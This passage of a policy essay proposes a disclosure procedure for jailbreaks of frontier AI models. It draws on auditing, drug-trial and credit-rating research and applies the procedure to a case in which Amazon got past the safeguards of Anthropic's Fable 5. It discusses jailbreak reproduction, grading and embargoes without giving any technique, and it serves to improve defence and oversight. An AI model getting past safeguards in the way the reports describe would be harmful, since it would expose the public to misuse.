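The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% cut. Part of this drop comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the improvement. The board reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit.

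The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

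Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. It had still not introduced the rechecks in 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), which suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. Two other Indian states considered the scheme but made no changes. India's national audit rules of 2025 provide for random selection of auditors, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves, and that the government left payment to later guidelines.

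### Random assignment on a national scale

Italy has tried random assignment on a much larger scale. Mayors used to choose the auditors who reviewed their own town's budget, until a 2011 reform replaced their choice with a random draw. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that had switched with towns that hadn't yet. It finds that the reform raised debt repayments by 9% and budget surpluses by 8%, mainly because towns collected more property tax.

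Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited, and afterwards fewer than 1% did. Town finances improved mostly where the new auditor lived at least an hour away, but finances are only indirect evidence of whether the audits became more truthful. The reform was unpopular with the people it constrained, and in 2019 large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

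AI developers choose their evaluators much as Gujarat's plants and Italy's mayors chose their auditors, and some developers also pay their evaluators. The big difference is that AI has far fewer candidates. Almost 14,000 new auditors joined the Italian list after the reform and made up about 60% of it, whereas OpenAI's November agreements covered four organisations. A random draw among four organisations gives little protection if two of them have ties to the developer. In a later summary of her work, Vannutelli adds that the reform helped more where auditors had more expertise, and that there may be a trade-off between independence and knowledge. METR, which has social ties to developers, faces the same trade-off.

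Rechecks of AI evaluations would also have to work differently. In Gujarat, the colleges rechecked 20% of readings, so an auditor who invented ten had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one rechecked. At the same rate, an evaluator that writes one report a year would wait five years, on average, for a recheck, so a second team would have to recheck some of the claims in every report. The colleges only had to sample the same chimney, but this team would need the evidence the developer had redacted and a saved copy of the model, in case the developer changed the hosted version before the recheck.

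Random assignment can't be applied to finders whom nobody hired. Amazon, Brave and Muddy Waters all decided for themselves what to test, but a third party could still have rechecked their reports.

### When declaring an interest helps

Requiring finders to declare their interests takes far less effort than rechecking their work, and the requirement can also cover finders whom nobody hired. However, declarations can make advice worse.

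In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain describes an experiment that he published with George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005. They had 147 students play a game with jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to an estimator, who saw it for about ten seconds from a few feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high.

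Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48 on average, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those whose conflict was declared to the estimator $24.16. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators discounted the advice after a declaration, but too little to make up for the extra exaggeration. They earned less when they knew about the conflict than when they didn't.

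Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or because they feel that warned listeners can look after themselves. Follow-up experiments strongly supported the second explanation, but support for the first was mixed because a smaller group of advisers became more restrained.

Declaring a conflict of interest can also pressure the listener to follow the advice. In another experiment, advisers recommended one of two dice games, and some would win a prize only if the listener picked the worse game. Of the listeners advised to pick the worse game, 52% did so when they didn't know about the adviser's interest, and 81% did when the adviser declared it. Listeners who heard the declaration trusted the advice less but felt awkward about refusing it. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser told them about the interest privately, or when they had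 time to think before choosing.

Vague warnings may have no effect. Cain and Moore showed 112 students a figure that was 50% too high or too low before asking them for facts such as the population of the United States. The wrong figures strongly influenced the answers. Some students had read a warning that the source "may have been trying" to push them one way or another, but the warning made no significant difference. CTS Labs' disclaimer in its report on AMD was similarly vague.

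Declarations work better when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) first repeated the earlier result with 97 pairs of people, who estimated the number of filled dots in a grid. They then let advisers choose between a fee that rewarded accuracy and one that rewarded overestimates. Many advisers who knew they would have to declare their choice turned down the fee for overestimates, and most of those who refused it gave ethical reasons.

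| What the researchers measured | Interest hidden | Interest declared |
|---|---|---|
| Coin jars: how far advice exceeded the adviser's own estimate | $3.32 | More than $7 |
| Dots, conflict unavoidable: how far advice exceeded the true number | 29 | 92 |
| Dice: listeners who followed bad advice | 52% | 81% |
| Dots, conflict avoidable: advisers who accepted it | 63% | 33% |
| The same choice, offered to 248 university alumni | 39% | 16% |

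Other experiments have found that declarations reduce bias when listeners can punish advisers or learn from repeated rounds. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Most real bias is unintentional, and a biased adviser can plausibly say that the advice was sincere. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the distinction between lying and unintentional bias is useful for AI flaws. A finder who rates a jailbreak one level too high, or a developer who rates it one level too low, can always say that the rating was an honest judgement.

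These experiments used small sums and mostly involved strangers who met once. An official who receives a jailbreak report can ask technical staff to test it, and probably feels no social pressure to please the finder. A finder that publishes often, such as FAR.AI, also has a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy argue in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory declarations may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. A short seller with one big report has much less reason to protect its reputation for future reports.

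Readers can't be relied on to correct a biased severity rating just because its author declared an interest. A declaration is more useful to whoever decides which reports need a second opinion. It can also discourage conflicts that are easy to avoid, such as an evaluator's staff buying a developer's shares. It can do little about Amazon's stake in Anthropic, because Amazon would not sell the stake just to report flaws without a conflict.

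### Who pays for drug trials

For decades, medical journals have asked researchers to declare their funding, so reviewers can compare trials by who paid for them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would.

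Poor technique doesn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). Cochrane concluded that the standard checks miss some bias. A sponsor can, for example, compare its drug with a weak alternative in an otherwise well-run trial. But companies may also be good at picking drugs that work, and a comparison of existing studies can't fully separate the two explanations. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

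AI testers have the same freedom to choose what to test, as Amazon did with Fable 5. Cochrane also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results less often than those of unsponsored studies did (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Similarly, the reports on St. Jude Medical and AMD described real flaws but exaggerated their significance.

The main reform in medicine has been registration, in which researchers publicly state what they will measure before a trial begins. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials funded by the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard for these trials, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because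 heart treatments may also have become harder to improve on. Most of the money was public, so the study is also weak evidence of how far registration restrains a commercial sponsor.

An evaluator planning to compare several models could easily register the plan in advance, and CAISI did something close to this when it fixed its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4. Registration works much less well for chance discoveries, because an engineer who stumbles on a jailbreak at work has no plan to register. Publicly registering a plan to attack a particular safeguard would also let the developer prepare for the test.

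### Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The company selling the bond pays the large agencies for their ratings, and it can hire another agency if it expects a better rating there. Agencies paid this way rated the mortgage-backed securities whose collapse helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. This gap provided a natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, then rose to match them once issuers paid. The increase came in bonds with high expected fees or weak credit, where the temptation to inflate ratings was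 greatest.

Later evidence supports this. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one and found a larger gap between their ratings when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined bundles of debt that one leading agency had rated AAA, its top rating. Before April 2007, 91% of them met only the agency's own standard for the next rating down. This shows how far an agency can depart from its published method, but not how much fees contributed.

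Governments have mostly let issuers keep paying the credit rating agencies that rate their securities. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the agencies to charge upfront, so that they would earn something even if the issuer chose another agency. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services they could sell to companies they rate. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain securities, much as Gujarat assigned auditors, but the final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it.

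More competition among credit rating agencies doesn't necessarily improve their ratings. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that ratings became higher and less informative as Fitch, a third issuer-paid agency, gained business. But *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that ratings by S&P, which is also issuer-paid, became more responsive to a company's credit risk after an investor-paid agency began covering that company.

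If AI evaluation works similarly, adding more evaluators for developers to choose from could make assessments more lenient, while adding one that answers to insurers or large customers could make the others more careful. The comparison is imperfect because an investor-paid agency can learn a lot from companies' public accounts, while someone outside an AI developer can test a released model but can't see its training data or monitoring logs. Researchers can also eventually check credit ratings against defaults, but if a developer fixes a jailbreak before anyone uses it, nobody will find out whether it deserved a critical rating.

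### Aviation reports that go to NASA

In aviation, warnings that weren't shared were a bigger problem than exaggerated ones. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. A finder who reports a jailbreak to only one of several affected developers creates the same danger.

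The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had good reason not to confess mistakes to the FAA, so it arranged for NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, largely with the FAA's money. It has no power to punish pilots or order repairs. A report goes through these steps:

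1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker describes what happened and gives a name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person to ask questions.
3. They remove the identifying details and return the part with the person's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing.
4. NASA adds the anonymous account to a public database and alerts the FAA or others if it describes a hazard.

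FAA rules bar the agency from using reports made to NASA to punish anyone, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can put the violation on the pilot's record, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, incompetence, or pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

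NASA has received around two million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. That is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes on these terms, though many probably file partly to get the waiver. The evidence that the system prevents crashes is much weaker. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but cockpit warning systems and training improved over the same period, and nobody has run a controlled test. NASA warns that the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because they are voluntary and it doesn't verify most of them.

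The system suits AI flaws better than the remedies for auditors do in one respect, because it was designed for people nobody hired to look for problems. It also lets them report to someone other than the official who can shut something down. A body like NASA's could have had analysts read Amazon's report on Fable 5 and question the researchers before anyone in the cabinet heard about the report.

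People who report AI flaws would need protection from a different source than pilots do. Pilots fear penalties from the FAA, which can promise not to impose them. Someone who jailbreaks a model mostly fears the developer, which can sue or close their account, and no agency can waive those threats without a new law or the developer's agreement. Aviation's public database wouldn't be suitable for AI either, because an account of a near miss helps other pilots, while a working jailbreak also helps attackers.

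Anonymity is a harder problem because removing a finder's name can also hide the finder's interest. NASA loses little by removing pilots' names, since a pilot who admits to flying at the wrong altitude rarely gains from exaggerating the mistake. A rival or a short seller, by contrast, may gain a great deal from exaggerating a flaw in an AI model. The body receiving the reports could keep the finder's identity secret and still tell readers what kind of interest the finder has. But when only a handful of companies have early access to a model, a phrase such as "an investor that also hosts the model" may be enough to identify the company.

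## A disclosure procedure for frontier models

Researchers, companies and think tanks have published several plans for handling reports of AI flaws. Most are about where a report should go and who should act on it, with much less about what the finder stands to gain. A coordinator could easily ask the finder about this when the report arrives.

### Existing proposals

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, a group of academics and security specialists, set out the basic design in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They called for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for getting each report to everyone affected. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee had already proposed an adjudication process to decide which reported flaws are valid, in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024). A trial at the hacking conference DEF CON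 used such a process. Participants received a description of what the model was meant to do and prepared statistical evidence of its failures, and an independent panel mediated disputes.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, describe that trial and present a working version of the reporting system. FLARE-AI is an open-source website, launched in July 2026, which works like this:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The site sends people with such material to specialised authorities instead.
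2. The reporter fills in six required fields, and up to 30 in all.
3. The site turns the answers into a machine-readable report and suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive it.
4. The reporter chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it independently.

CERT/CC, the coordinator for software flaws, is one of the recipients. Its experts review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think disclosure is warranted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the site at launch as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

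The FLARE-AI team also compared 12 existing reporting systems. Eight coordinated with other organisations and three accepted anonymous reports, but the team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. No category of information in the comparison covers a finder's financial interests. FLARE-AI can record a reporter's connection to the system, but the team's sample report gives the answer "independent observer", which a short seller could also truthfully give.

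Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to change their programmes first. Confidentiality agreements would cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Finders could still tell governments and other affected developers, and could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Developers would publish their grading criteria, and a finder could appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leaders signed off, and the overrides would appear in published statistics. Later, a clearinghouse would check finders' identities, grade their reports, notify affected developers and governments at the same time, and pay bounties with the developers' money.

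The Frontier Model Forum, which its member companies support, prefers to build on existing channels. In March 2025 its six members, including Amazon and Anthropic, agreed to share information about jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The forum's director told Congress on 4 June 2026 that strengthening trusted channels would be faster than creating new institutions (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

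A week later, Amazon's finding about Anthropic's model reached a cabinet secretary by telephone, although both companies had signed the forum's agreement. It is not publicly known whether Amazon also used the forum's channel. Either way, the agreement among developers gave officials no way to check what they heard. Meserole is still right to ask for clear guidance on antitrust and export-control law, because any clearinghouse that passes secrets between competitors will need it.

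*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, is the proposal closest to the Fable 5 problem. Published during the shutdown, it recommends that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the NSA run a standing process for handling reported jailbreaks. The two agencies would reproduce a jailbreak and its variants, try it on models across the industry, and grade how widely it works, how long a task it keeps working through, what it unlocks and how many people could use it. The grade would determine the response, which could range from a patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public access. This process would have answered most of the technical questions officials faced in June. Its weakness is that CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the export controls, and the NSA might want to keep a good jailbreak for itself.

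The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed a single federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks, according to War on the Rocks. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory independent evaluation before release. Such evaluation might catch some flaws earlier, but Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards within two days even though testers had spent thousands of hours on the model before its release.

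### What the law requires

Most of the relevant law regulates developers rather than finders. In the European Union, developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR (2025) published a template company safety policy, based mainly on that code, that includes independent external assessments and deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The code's deadlines for a first report range from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Developers who follow the code should use qualified independent evaluators, unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for such evaluators and found none.

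California and New York are the only American jurisdictions with enforceable duties for frontier developers, according to Just Security. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both make developers disclose what their models can do, but neither lets a regulator stop a release or demand a repair. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, while the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly depends on actual harm, so Amazon's finding would probably not have counted.

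Congress has passed nothing comparable. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes two proposals from June 2026: a blueprint from OpenAI and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Companies' own promises of independent evaluation, such as the White House Accord, can mean very different things. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits".

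These laws offer finders little in return for reporting. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, examined ten state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of them. Evaluators have begun to set their own rules through AEF-1, a voluntary standard that requires them to publish a disclosure policy. Transluce wrote its policy to meet that standard. None of these laws or standards requires finders whom nobody hired to declare their interests.

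### The steps of a combined procedure

The proposals above already contain most of a better procedure. The table adds the missing parts, marked "new".

| Step | What happens | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration | The finder files a standard report and declares its interests | Standard report: Longpre and colleagues. Declaration: new |
| 2. Notice | The developer and a coordinator get the report together, and the coordinator warns other affected developers within a day | Notice to all affected developers: Barton-Cooper and Gleave. One-day limit: new |
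| 3. Reproduction | A randomly assigned laboratory, paid from a pooled fund, tests the jailbreak, its variants and other models | Tests: CNAS. Random assignment: new for jailbreaks, adapted from Gujarat's audits |
| 4. Grading | Two graders who don't know the finder's identity apply a public scale | Public criteria and appeals: Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Hidden identity: new |
| 5. Government | A named office hears at once about potentially severe findings, and acts before reproduction only in an emergency | Early notice: Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Limits on action: new |
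| 6. Trading blackout | People who know about the flaw don't trade on it | Safety-only use of shared information: Frontier Model Forum. Blackout: new |
| 7. Public record | The coordinator publishes the finding after a fixed embargo | Statistics: Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Individual grades, disputes and interests: new |

The declaration would list the finder's financial stakes in any affected developer, including shares, loans and convertible notes. It would also list the finder's cloud contracts with that developer, competing products, government work, and any bets on share prices. It would state who asked for the test and when, and which other models the finder tested.

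A person with nothing to declare could tick one box. The coordinator would use the answers to decide which reports need a second laboratory, but could not reject a report because of them. A finder who gave false answers would lose the programme's legal protection and any bounty.

To reproduce a flaw, the laboratory would need the model and its safeguards as they were when the finder tested them, so the developer would have to keep a saved copy of both. The laboratory would report how many times it tried. If an attack works one time in ten, 30 independent attempts would give a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of seeing it work at least once. A second team would recheck a random sample of the laboratory's results, as in Gujarat.

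Anthropic supports part of the funding idea. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funning its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it but says pooled or government funding would be better. Money should not be the main obstacle. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which is at least $400 million a year between them. If a reproduction cost $50,000 (an invented figure), 2% of the annual sum would pay for 160 a year.

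Graders would see the laboratory's results but not the finder's name or declaration. The coordinator would also hide the developer's name where possible, though this will often be difficult because models have recognisable styles. To score how easily attackers could discover the technique, graders need some facts about how the finder discovered it. The coordinator could tell them that it took a skilled team two days, without naming the team. If the two graders' scores differed by more than one level, a third grader would decide, and the developer could publish a dissent.

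The trading blackout would begin when a person learns of the flaw and end one full trading day after publication. It would cover the finder, the coordinator, the laboratory, the graders and informed staff at the developer. A company like Amazon could keep managing its investments if the people managing them knew nothing about the finding. A short seller could keep a position opened before the discovery but not add to it. The short seller could still profit if the price fell on publication, though probably less than from a surprise announcement with no fix ready.

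Developers could accept the 30-day and 45-day embargo limits that Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets for other people's software. The public record would omit the prompt for as long as it worked on any major model, and would never contain instructions for a weapon. It would include the grade, the time the fix took, the kinds of interest the finder declared, and when the government was told.

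### When a government may act first

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose notifying governments about every jailbreak at the same time as developers. A narrower rule is probably better, because a steady flow of minor jailbreaks would make the serious ones harder to notice. The coordinator would tell the government about a jailbreak the same day if the finder's evidence, taken at face value, could justify one of the top two grades. The government would hear about the rest after grading.

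Officials also need a rule for acting before a laboratory has confirmed anything. Let p be the chance that the report is right about the danger, h the harm each day if it is right and the model stays available, and c the daily cost of a restriction. Acting at once is worthwhile when

p × h > c

Suppose p is 0.2, h is 50 and a complete shutdown costs 20 (invented values). The expected harm is 10 a day, so officials should wait for the laboratory. If they learn that attackers are already using the technique, p might rise to 0.8 and the expected harm to 40, which would justify a shutdown. But a narrower measure, such as blocking cybersecurity requests, might cost only 5, so it could be worth taking immediately even at the lower probability.

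Officials could act before the laboratory had reproduced the jailbreak only if they had evidence that attackers were using it, or that it could cause severe and irreversible harm before the laboratory finished. They would choose the narrowest measure likely to work and give the developer written reasons. The measure would lapse after 72 hours unless the laboratory had confirmed the danger or the developer had obstructed the test. Without the exception for obstruction, a developer could escape a restriction by withholding the saved model.

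Three days is a demanding but realistic deadline for many jailbreaks. According to CNAS, Britain's AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Reproducing a jailbreak from written steps should take less time than inventing it, although testing variants and harder tasks would take longer.

A coordinator can't bind a government to any of this. A department could adopt the rule voluntarily but could easily abandon it under pressure, so the limits would be dependable only if Congress wrote them into law. Other countries would need similar arrangements, because a jailbreak of an American model can harm people anywhere.

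### The Fable 5 case under this procedure

Suppose the procedure had been in place when Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Amazon had filed its report by 11 June.

| Date | What happened | What the procedure would have required |
|---|---|---|
| By 11 June | Amazon gets past the safeguards and tells Anthropic | Amazon also tells the coordinator and declares its interests |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy describes the finding to the Treasury secretary by telephone | The named office receives the written report, and the coordinator assigns a laboratory |
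| 12 June | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models, then impose export controls | Without evidence of an emergency, officials wait or seek a narrower block with written reasons |
| 14 June | Security experts publish a letter, mostly without having read the report | The laboratory delivers its first results |
| 15–30 June | Anthropic trains a new classifier while Fable 5 is offline | Graders rate the finding, and Fable 5 stays online unless the results justify a restriction |
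| 11 or 26 July | The report remains unpublished | The coordinator publishes a record, 30 or 45 days after the report |

The declaration would have changed how officials read the warning. According to CNAS, the administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". Officials would also have read on the first page about Amazon's investment in Anthropic, its competing models and its government business, and they would have known who asked for the test.

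The laboratory's results matter more than the declaration. If weaker models could do everything the technique got out of Fable 5, including on harder tasks, then by Sunday evening officials would have had a written reason to leave the model online. If the technique unlocked abilities that only a Mythos-level model has, officials would have had much better grounds for a restriction than a phone call, and Anthropic would have found it hard to dismiss the finding as minor.

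Some of the damage might have happened even with this procedure. Jassy could still have telephoned Bessent, and Lutnick could still have used export controls unless the law stopped him. If the real reason for the order was the administration's earlier disputes with Anthropic, or its reported suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos, the administration would still have had that reason after a careful test of one jailbreak removed a justification for the order.

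The laboratory also would not have settled how much risk officials should accept from the next jailbreak. It could try variants for three days and find nothing, and an attacker might succeed on the tenth day. Anthropic would still have had to choose how many harmless coding requests to block to stop this technique. A journalist might still have learned the technique's outline by 15 June, since more people would have known about it.

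### Objections

The developer gets the report immediately and can start a repair without waiting for a grade, and the emergency rule lets a government act on the first day. These provisions reduce the risk that declarations, laboratories and graders will delay the response to an urgent threat, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to shut down hospitals. The emergency rule can still fail, for example if nobody has noticed that attackers are using a jailbreak. Waiting three days in that case would be a serious mistake. A government could avoid it by shutting down every reported model, but that would itself do great harm.

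The forum raises the opposite concern, that early deadlines produce unreliable reports. The 72-hour report should therefore cover only what the laboratory did and observed, and the final grade can come later.

A declaration could also deter finders. Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that long forms would lead to fewer reports, and some finders will not want a developer to know who employs them. The coordinator could accept anonymous reports and record the finder's interests as unknown, which would be a reason for a second test. It should also withhold finders' declarations from the developer until the grade is final. In return, finders would get legal protection and a fixed publication date, which most AI programmes don't offer.

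A voluntary disclosure procedure has the most difficulty attracting people with the most to gain elsewhere. A short seller with a frightening jailbreak may prefer to publish it at once, and the procedure cannot prevent that. But a large enough bounty can make reporting more attractive to a researcher who would otherwise sell the jailbreak to the short seller.

Developers might use declared conflicts to dismiss true reports, as St. Jude Medical's defenders could have done with MedSec's. The procedure therefore hides the declaration from graders and forbids the coordinator from rejecting a report because of it. In Amazon's case, the developer already knew the finder and its interests, so hiding the declaration would have achieved little. The better protection is to have the laboratory's results and the grade complete before anyone publishes an argument about motives.

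Protecting the clearinghouse from its funders is harder. If developers could withdraw their money after an embarrassing grade, the coordinator would be tempted to grade leniently, as credit rating agencies are when the issuers they rate pay them. Developers could instead commit to several years of payments under a formula based on revenue, with no say over staff, laboratories or grades. Insurers and large customers could contribute too, since they lose money when a flaw goes unrepaired. But developers would still supply the saved models and much of the expertise, and a coordinator that depends on their cooperation may go easy on them even if its budget is secure. Government money would reduce that dependence but make the coordinator depend on the government, as CAISI does.

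Finally, there may be too few experts without ties to developers, since even METR would fail the test of independence that Gyges proposes. However, reproducing a jailbreak is easier to staff than embedded evaluation, because a laboratory can do most of it from outside the company. University groups, security firms and national institutes could join the panel. The rule should exclude laboratories with financial ties to the developer or the finder. It should require social ties to be disclosed, but they should not disqualify a laboratory.

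Using two laboratories for the most serious findings would help further. If three laboratories on a panel of ten secretly favoured the developer, a single random draw would pick one of them 30% of the time. If two different laboratories were drawn, both would be biased only about 7% of the time (3/10 × 2/9). If two laboratories on a panel of four were biased, the figure would be 17%, so the coordinator would need to recruit more laboratories before random assignment could help much.
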